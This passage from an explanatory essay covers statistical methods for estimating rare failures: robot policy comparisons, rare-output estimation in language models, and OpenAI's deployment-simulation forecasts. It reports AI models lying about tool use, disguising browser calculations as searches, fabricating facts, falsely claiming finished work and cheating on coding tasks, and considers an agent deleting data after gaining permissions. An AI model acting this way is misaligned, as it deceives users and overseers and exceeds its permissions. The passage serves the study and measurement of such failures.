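These intervals overlap, but testing both policies in the same situations makes the difference clearer, as in the comparison of ACAS X with TCAS. Suppose both fail in 3 situations, only A fails in 12, and only B fails in 2. If A and B were equally good, each of the 14 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would be 1.3 per cent. This calculation is called the exact McNemar test.

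The calculation assumes that the team chose the number of trials in advance. Stopping as soon as the result looks convincing gives chance more opportunities to mislead. Checking an ordinary 5 per cent test at ten evenly spaced points raises the probability of a false alarm to about 19 per cent. A sequential test allows a check after every trial. One simple version works like a bet:

1. Start with a score of 1.
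2. Multiply it by 1.5 whenever only A fails, and by 0.5 whenever only B fails.
3. Conclude that B is better if the score reaches 20.

If the policies are equally good, the expected score stays the same, because 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1. The probability that the score reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however long the test runs. In the example, the final score would be 1.5¹² × 0.5² ≈ 32. The team could have stopped after 8 disagreements if all 8 favoured B, and after 13 at the latest.

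*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025) presents a more refined sequential test for comparing two policies, designed to stop after nearly the fewest trials possible. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to ranking several policies and uses the results so far to assign further trials. It assumes independent trials under unchanging conditions, and its developers warn that it can still need many hardware trials.

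In Hickok's tests on the real arm, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 10 arrangements where Galaxea 0.5 alone failed, and failed in 5 where Galaxea 0.5 succeeded. By the exact McNemar test, a split at least this uneven would occur 30 per cent of the time if the two were equally likely to succeed. The betting score would be only 1.8. If the true split is two to one, a team would need about 200 arrangements for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result.

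Simulation can also make the real trials more informative. Suppose the team simulates policy A in the same 50 situations and sees 10 failures, 9 of them in situations where the real robot also failed. In 5,000 further simulated situations drawn from the same distribution, A fails 22 per cent of the time. The paired runs show that the simulator misses failures in 10 per cent of cases on balance, so the team adds this correction:

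p̂ = 0.22 + (15 − 10)/50 = 0.32

The standard error is about 5.1 percentage points, compared with 6.5 from the hardware trials alone. Getting the same precision without simulation would take about 80 hardware trials. More simulation would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 paired differences.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea with intervals that remain valid for small samples. The experiments measured how well a robot arm picks up different objects, with partial credit for partial success. Each test used 60 pairs of real and simulated results and hundreds or thousands of further simulations. The method saved over 25 per cent of the hardware trials when the correlation between paired results was 0.72, over 20 per cent when it was 0.59, and none when it was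 about zero. If real and simulated results have equal variance, this correction reduces the standard error only when their correlation is above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues also raised the correlation by using the same random seed for the policy in the simulated and real tests, and by averaging the simulated result over 20 starting positions close to each real one.

The correction is much less useful for rare failures. Suppose a policy completes 50 hardware trials and the 50 matching simulations without a failure, and a million further simulations give a failure rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. All the paired differences are zero, so the combined estimate is also 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, with an apparent relative error of about 5 per cent. But 50 failure-free hardware trials can only rule out a real failure probability above about 6 per cent. Ruling out a probability above 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ would take about 8,300 failure-free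 hardware trials. At 38 seconds each, the typical time for Galaxea 0.5 in Hickok's tests, these would take about 88 hours of robot time, not counting scene resets.

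## Language models: estimating the probability of rare outputs

A robot's tester has to approximate friction and camera images, but a language model's tester can run the model itself as often as the computing budget allows. Testing a single answer to a given request therefore involves no simulator gap, as long as the test uses the same model and settings as the finished product. The difficulty is that serious failures are rare per answer, while the number of answers is very large. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure in one answer per million would happen about 2,500 times a day.

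### Tokens as actions

A language model writes one token at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition simply adds that token to the text. The complete output is the trajectory. At every step the model calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, so a tester with access to these numbers can work out the exact probability of an output y for a prompt x:

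P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In the driving tests, the randomness came from a traffic model that someone had to build, but here it comes from the policy, which is the language model itself. If the tester samples an output y for a prompt x from an altered model Q instead of the original model P, the importance weight is P(y | x) / Q(y | x), and both probabilities can be computed directly from the two networks. A program or a second language model, called the grader, classifies each output as a failure or not.

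The requests still come from outside. If D(x) is the probability that a user sends prompt x, and c(x) is the probability that the answer to x is a failure, then

p = Σ D(x) c(x)

This is the formula for the small aircraft encounter, with prompts in place of starting positions. It includes input risk, which comes from variation in the prompts, and sampling risk, which comes from the random choice of tokens after a fixed prompt.

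Two models can have the same p and need different tests. Suppose model A always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others, while model B fails once in a million answers to any prompt. Repeating a harmless prompt won't expose A's failures, but anyone who finds a bad prompt can make A fail at will. Blocking the bad prompts would fix A but not B, which fails at random on ordinary requests.

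### Random inputs and a single token

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) isolated input risk by using greedy decoding, which removes sampling risk because it always picks the most probable token. They asked how often a random prompt would make the model produce one particular token next.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial prompt distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words. The reference probabilities came from running 2³² prompts (about 4.3 billion) for each combination of model and distribution, and only target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ were kept. Each estimation method was allowed only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. The reference values are rough for the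 rarest tokens, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling searches for prompts that trigger the target token and reweights them. Activation extrapolation, which needs no such prompt, records the network's internal values just before the network picks a token, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

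Both approaches beat direct sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. But importance sampling can only work if the search finds a prompt that triggers the token. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. The search would fail on this network, even though the probability of each output is easy to calculate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

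In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran these tests and found that the importance sampling estimates often drop to zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have.

The ranking of methods also depends on how heavily the tester penalises an estimate that is too low. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

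p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

When the scoring penalises underestimates more than overestimates, for example 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, activation extrapolation beats the splitting method that Parulekar and Liu propose, because extrapolation tends to overestimate. When they penalise both directions about equally, the splitting method does as well or better. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

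Wu and Hilton acknowledge that outputting a single token is an unrealistic example of a failure, since a developer could filter that token out. The tokens in their prompts are also independent of one another, unlike those in real requests.

### Five-nines reliability

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, measured input risk on models that people use. "Five nines" means 99.999 per cent reliability, or at most ten failures per million. They varied the names and numbers in templates of school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. For each version tested, the model answered several times and the majority answer counted. Voting removes most of the sampling risk, so the remaining failures come mainly from the input.

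These failures cluster on a few inputs. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 per cent of the failures of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction was 2/7. In one, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the recipe used one cup of water, because the model converted the cup into 16 teaspoons. On another problem template, 81 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when the area was 35.

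Clustering of this kind suits the cross-entropy method. Kim and colleagues use the method to raise the probability of sampling values that appear in failures, then add a defensive mixture. For Gemini on one template, this needed 156 times fewer runs than direct sampling to reach the same precision.

That figure is atypical. With the most votes per problem and a tenth of the runs drawn from the nominal distribution, the median saving across 17 combinations of model and template was a factor of about 4.6, and one combination showed no saving. More votes generally increase the saving. For Qwen on one template, going from 4 to 16 votes raised it from a factor of 3.7 to 16.4, because voting removes the scattered errors and leaves the systematic ones.

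On the template Kim and colleagues use to compare all three models, gpt-oss-20b failed 254 times per million, Gemini 328 times and Qwen 614 times. On an ordinary benchmark, all three would score above 99.9 per cent and be hard to tell apart. But even the best model's failure rate is about 25 times the 10 per million allowed by five nines (99.999 per cent) reliability. For combinations with no failures, the bound of 5.3 per million comes from the exact binomial formula for a million runs, not from importance sampling.

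The method would work poorly at 99.999% reliability because it learns only from whether each answer is right or wrong, not from near misses. At ten failures per million runs, even the largest learning batch, 100,000 runs, would contain one failure on average. A tester could also run all 100,000 versions of a template, so needing fewer runs matters more for problems with too many versions to enumerate.

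### Choosing the distribution of requests

These tests treated all versions of a problem as equally likely, regardless of how often users ask them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) have the same limitation in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, which studies models they can only query. They draw random points and convert each into a string of tokens using the vocabulary of a separate open model. They then use multilevel splitting to move the points towards prompts that produce extremely long answers. With as few as 200 queries, they estimate the probability of such answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

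The strings need not resemble anything a user would type, and the estimates change substantially when a different open model supplies the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in use.

Some users also try to cause failures, so *SCARCE* (2026) treats the share of adversarial users as an adjustable input when estimating the probability of a safety violation per conversational turn. This share is as hard to predict as its counterpart for KataGo, the proportion of opponents who know the ring attack.

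### The same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study the risk that comes from sampling when the prompt is fixed. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, without trying to bypass the refusals. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled from the model's own token probabilities.

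| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, and the share of answers that were harmful can be far smaller. If each answer to a request has probability c of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 is 1 − (1 − c)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 63 per cent when c is one in 10,000. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would have the same effect, so the right-hand column is very sensitive to grading errors.

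The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it gives them to more.

### Sampling from an altered model

Sampling ten thousand answers per request takes too much computation for routine testing. Angell and colleagues instead change the model's internal activations to make the failure more likely, then sample from a mixture of this shifted model and the original. They use the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose how strong the shift is, how much of the original to mix in at each token, and after how many tokens to switch back to the original entirely.

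Switching back to the original model is useful because later tokens then have the same probability under both models and leave the importance weight unchanged. Mixing the two models at every token gives less protection against large weights than Hesterberg's defensive mixture, which draws some whole runs from the original model. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, one token can at most double the weight, but 20 tokens can multiply it by about a million.

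The estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A sample of 500 was enough to estimate a harmful-answer probability of around one in 10,000. With 500 direct samples, a tester would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answer.

The comparison is most reliable for the more common failures. At a probability of one in 1,000, the 10,000 direct samples contain about ten harmful answers, which narrows the true value only to between 0.05 and 0.18 per cent. At one in 10,000, they contain about one. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests where direct sampling found no harmful answers, so their checks provide little evidence about rarer failures. One of their estimates, for Phi-4, is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is far too low for them to verify.

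They then had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording, about two million times higher. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be an overestimate, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produce harmful answers.

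An evaluation therefore has to consider sampling risk and input risk together. Suppose 25 wordings of a request are equally common, and the probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁷ for 24 of them and 0.28 for the other. The average is about 1.1 per cent, nearly all of it from that one wording. Even a precise estimate for any of the other 24 would understate the average by a factor of about 100,000.

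### How weights grow with length

The importance weight has one factor per token, so small differences compound, as they did from second to second in the small aircraft encounter. Suppose the model chooses between two equally likely words at each step, and the altered model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Choosing the first word multiplies the weight by 0.83, and choosing the second multiplies it by 1.25. Over 50 steps, the weight can be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 70,000.

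Suppose also that these choices don't affect whether the output is a failure. Each step still reduces the effective sample size of the failing outputs by 4 per cent. After 50 steps, 1,000 failing outputs are equivalent to about 130 equally weighted ones. After 500 steps, the reduction factor is about 10⁻⁹, so a few very large weights would dominate any sample of practical size.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, by Yang, Mittal and colleagues, separates this problem from the rarity of the failure. If h is the share of failures among outputs from the altered model, and N is the number of outputs, then

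(relative error)² = [(1 − h)/h + χ²/h] / N

χ² measures how unevenly the altered model has raised the probabilities of different failing outputs. It is zero if the model has raised them all by the same factor. With h = 0.5, χ² = 0 and N = 100, the relative error is 10 per cent. In the 50-step example, χ² is about 6.7, which increases the error to 38 per cent even though half the outputs still fail.

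### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues obtain the altered model by further training a copy of the original. In each of 300 rounds, the copy generates 128 outputs. Training then adjusts the copy's weights to raise a search signal minus a penalty. In the simplest case, the signal is the average log-probability of a target word. The penalty applies at every token where the copy's probabilities differ from the original's.

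The search signal only guides the training, and a separate yes-or-no test defines the event, so the method can start without any examples of the event. Angell and colleagues, by contrast, need examples of harmful outputs to build their altered model.

If the penalty is too weak, the copy learns a few ways of producing the event and neglects the rest, so most estimates are too low. If it is too strong, the event stays rare. The program adjusts the penalty during training according to the effective sample size of the outputs sampled so far. Yang and colleagues point out that this measure cannot reveal kinds of output that never appeared.

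The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of a particular word within the next 10 to 50 tokens. These events were chosen because their true probabilities, which go down to 10⁻⁹, are easy to calculate. At each step of an ordinary output, the tester records the probability of the target word and adds these up until the word first appears. Every output contributes to the estimate, even if the word never appears, and the relative errors were around 1 per cent for the rarest events. This shortcut makes importance sampling unnecessary for single words, so they serve only as test cases for failures that have no such shortcut.

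The table shows how many outputs from GPT-2 Small are needed for 95 per cent of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column compares total computation, including training.

| Event | Probability | Direct sampling | After training | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| One word in 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
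| Three words in order, in 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order, in 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |

Direct sampling needs about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of producing an output of probability p at least once, by the rule of three. If the output appears exactly once in those samples, the estimated probability is p/3, which is within a factor of ten of p.

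For single words with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the average saving was more than 800-fold at every level of accuracy tested. The saving is much smaller for three words because the copy has to cover the many arrangements in which they can appear. For common events, training the copy takes more computation than it saves. Estimating the probability of an ordered sequence that occurs 0.26 per cent of the time took about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling.

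With only 128 outputs after training, 95 per cent of the estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, a factor of about 15. For a true probability of 10⁻⁸, the estimate would usually lie between 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. This accuracy is enough to distinguish a one-in-100-million failure from a one-in-100,000 failure, but not two models whose failure rates differ by a factor of three.

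The models are small because checking the method takes far more computation than using it. Yang and colleagues drew 64,000 outputs for every event and method to see how widely the estimates scatter. The single-word tests alone took about 25 million passes through the networks, each on a batch of 128 sequences. A developer would need only a tiny fraction of that computation to get one estimate for a large model, but would be relying on a trend that may not hold, since Gemma-2 already needed about four times as many outputs as GPT-2 Small for words of similar rarity.

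### Copying promising outputs

Two other approaches avoid training an altered model. One, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), makes repeated random changes to complete outputs and favours changes that move a score towards the rare event. Yang and colleagues tested this method on their single-word events, giving it 1.38 times the computation their own method used. It estimated the probabilities of moderately rare events well but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Dorman and colleagues designed it to map graded scores such as readability, so a test on single words may understate how well it works.

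Liu and colleagues apply a form of multilevel splitting while the model is generating text. They start many outputs in parallel, pause at set points, and group the unfinished outputs by the network's internal values, which can indicate early whether an output is likely to fail. They then copy outputs in sparse groups and remove some from crowded ones. Copies share the original's weight equally, so an unfinished output with weight 0.001 that is split into ten copies continues as ten outputs with weight 0.0001 each.

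Every token comes from the original model, so the estimate involves no product of ratios that grows with length. The estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester forms the groups, and the tester can reuse the same outputs if the definition of failure changes. But the method depends on early signs of failure. If a harmless-looking answer becomes a failure at one improbable token near the end, the tester has no reason to copy it at the earlier pauses.

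### Long agent runs with tools

An agent alternates between writing text and receiving replies from tools, such as the output of a command or the contents of a web page. In principle, importance sampling extends easily to this case. If the tools behave the same way whichever model is writing, the probabilities of their replies cancel in the importance weight, which then depends only on the probabilities of the agent's own tokens. Angell and colleagues give similar formulas for conversations with a simulated user and for models that reason before answering, but they tested neither because they lacked the computing power. Yang and colleagues' longest outputs had 50 tokens, and none of their tests involved tools.

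The most obvious obstacle is the length of the output. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens, and the tester wants the failing runs to keep a tenth of their effective sample size. In the example with two equally likely words, the altered model could raise the probability of one word at each step only from 50 to about 50.8 per cent. It would be better to change only the few decisions that lead to the failure, as Feng and colleagues did with critical moments in traffic. A formula could identify those moments from the positions of the cars, but nobody has shown an equivalent for an agent's decisions.

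Finding a search signal is also harder. Yang and colleagues consider an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. The signal could reward the delete command, which every such failure requires, though many runs with that command would be harmless. Their preliminary tests suggest that the method tolerates such a broad signal, but that its errors grow as the signal matches the failure less closely. A signal that is too narrow is more dangerous, because if it rewards one way of deleting data and the agent usually uses another, the estimate will probably be far too low.

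The simulator gap also returns when a model uses tools. A tester can't let an agent delete real databases thousands of times, so the tests must run in a copy of the environment. The importance weights correct for sampling from an altered model, but not for differences between the copy and the real systems.

Finally, there is no practical way to check the estimate. Measuring a failure probability of one in 100,000 to within 10 per cent by direct sampling takes ten million runs, which would take one machine over 1,100 years if each run lasted an hour. The shortcut that gave the true values for single words doesn't work here, because no single token's probability gives the chance that an agent will eventually delete the wrong data.

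## GPT-5 releases: forecasts of misbehaviour checked after deployment

Developers can predict how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary chat, then check the forecast by counting misbehaviour after release. OpenAI did this in 2026 for GPT-5.4 and published the predictions with the results. Nobody can yet check an estimate of an agent's rarest failures.

Small tests can miss failures that are likely at the scale of a public release. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶ per query. In a million queries, the expected number of harmful answers is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. Real queries differ in risk. If query i produces a failure with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few very risky queries can account for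 most of that chance.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how risky the worst query in a large deployment will be from a much smaller test. For each test query they calculate pᵢ, which they call the elicitation probability, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries. The method relies on a result from extreme value theory that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three standard distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the relationship is linear in the tail. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy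 with other regularities in language models and because it fitted their data.

Suppose p is at least 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest 1 per cent of queries and at least 10⁻³ for the riskiest 0.1 per cent. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight-line extrapolation, it shrinks by another quarter with each further factor of ten in rarity, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The forecast p is therefore 0.6 per cent for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 2 per cent for the riskiest of 100,000. If the ten highest scores had happened to give a shrinkage of 15 per cent instead, the second forecast would be 0.7 per cent.

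To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and checked them against the queries they had held back. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Over all settings, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The other 28 per cent must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

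Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass. A smaller test sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. When the highest probability was below 50 per cent in the test set but above 50 per cent in the larger set, the method predicted the rise 75 per cent of the time.

The line can describe only the kinds of query that appear in the test. If one query in 50,000 triggers an unrelated failure, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98 per cent chance of containing none, and in that case the ten highest scores provide no information about that failure. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users change their behaviour. Their deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than their tests, whereas going from 1,000 queries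 to the 2.5 billion messages a day cited for ChatGPT is an increase of more than six orders of magnitude.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, estimates how common a misbehaviour will be instead of how bad the worst query is. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

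1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it. The part kept is called the prefix.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. Have a language-model grader label each answer for every listed misbehaviour. The share flagged is the forecast.
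6. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The forecast is a Monte Carlo estimate that uses a record of recent user requests as its nominal model. This avoids a weakness of the tests on artificial prompts, which relied on an invented distribution of requests.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and excluded conversations that had attached files or came from business customers, programmers accessing the models directly, or users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 involving harmful content or harm to vulnerable users and nine mostly involving deception, such as inventing the results of a search.

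For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier releases were all retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. This table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 answers.

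| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall by a large amount, but it tripled, so that forecast was 21 times too low.

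Many rates barely changed between the two models, so assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would simply continue gives about the same median error as the simulation, 1.5, when calculated from the published rates for all 20 behaviours. In the team's preregistered test, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the observed count, the simulation did no better than this assumption (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis was more favourable to the simulation, partly because of a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts. Williams and colleagues found the error after seeing the outcomes and corrected it.

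They point out that the simulation beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. But choosing behaviours by how much they changed puts the no-change assumption at a disadvantage, since it is then always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change.

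Predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting a rate. OpenAI's existing test uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among 13 large changes in harmful content over three releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the existing test in 7. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. By the exact McNemar test, a split that uneven would occur about 6 per cent of the time if the methods were equally good. Three of the five cases involved extremist content, for which the existing test had found no failures in any model and so could not predict a direction.

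Only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4, the release with blind forecasts. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the existing test predicted two of them correctly.

### A misbehaviour nobody had listed

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their automatic search of simulated answers would have revealed this before GPT-5.1's release. The result is retrospective and concerns one fairly common behaviour, so they call it limited evidence that the search can find new problems.

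The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003 per cent of answers, and a search of the real conversations found none. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the search finds every behaviour that appears at least ten times.

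### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the users and the model were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors did. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause of the simulation errors was software that generated answers differently from the public product, and they have since fixed it.

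OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, describes the same check on GPT-5.5. The median error had fallen to a factor of 1.2, but this check covers only harmful content and excludes errors from changes in what users ask. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one to reduce the effect of simulation errors. An error that affects both equally cancels out in the comparison. For the same reason, a robot simulator can rank policies correctly even when it gets their success rates wrong.

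### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent may edit files or send requests over a network. An unreleased model with access to the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second language model simulate the tools' replies.

Williams and colleagues tested a tool simulator on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to some network services. Another model then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information and 49.5 per cent of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

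That is good evidence that typical runs look realistic, but much weaker evidence about rare failures, because small simulation errors can matter a lot, as they do for robots. If one simulated run in 1,000 contained an obvious mistake, the judge's success rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, but those mistakes could easily change the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

OpenAI has used these simulations for later models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved more often than GPT-5.5, and that its most common kind of misbehaviour occurred in about 0.25 per cent of coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that a simulation of over 54,000 tasks produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

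The method replays one turn at a time, so it may miss failures that develop over a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company paused access until it had added new tests and monitoring.

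### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside testers cannot see OpenAI's conversations, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The forecast misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were also correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 64 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

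Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found that 95 per cent of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Given WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often as in real use, although the original conversations predate that model.

The errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample have at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contain only a greeting. An outside tester could use WildChat to find large differences between chat models, but it is a poor guide to how often an agent will fail.

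Outside testers usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive behaviours only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for answers that conceal uncertainty.

### Changing users and rare failures

A replay uses past requests, so its forecast can be wrong if a new model changes what users ask for. Suppose a model fails in 1 per cent of long research tasks and in no other requests, and such tasks make up 0.1 per cent of past requests. The forecast is one failure in 100,000 answers. If the new model is so good at research that users raise the share of these tasks to 1 per cent, the real rate will be ten times the forecast, even if the replay simulated each answer perfectly. The GPT-5 releases brought no change of that kind, but Williams and colleagues warn against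 treating their results as evidence for a model with very different abilities.

The prefixes also contain the old model's answers, so if the new model tends to make a small false claim early on and defend it later, a replay will rarely show it defending the claim. The team simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a million replayed conversations, but at ChatGPT's volume it would occur 250 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is importance sampling applied to the prompts. This would still miss failures that only new kinds of request trigger.

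### When the model recognises a test

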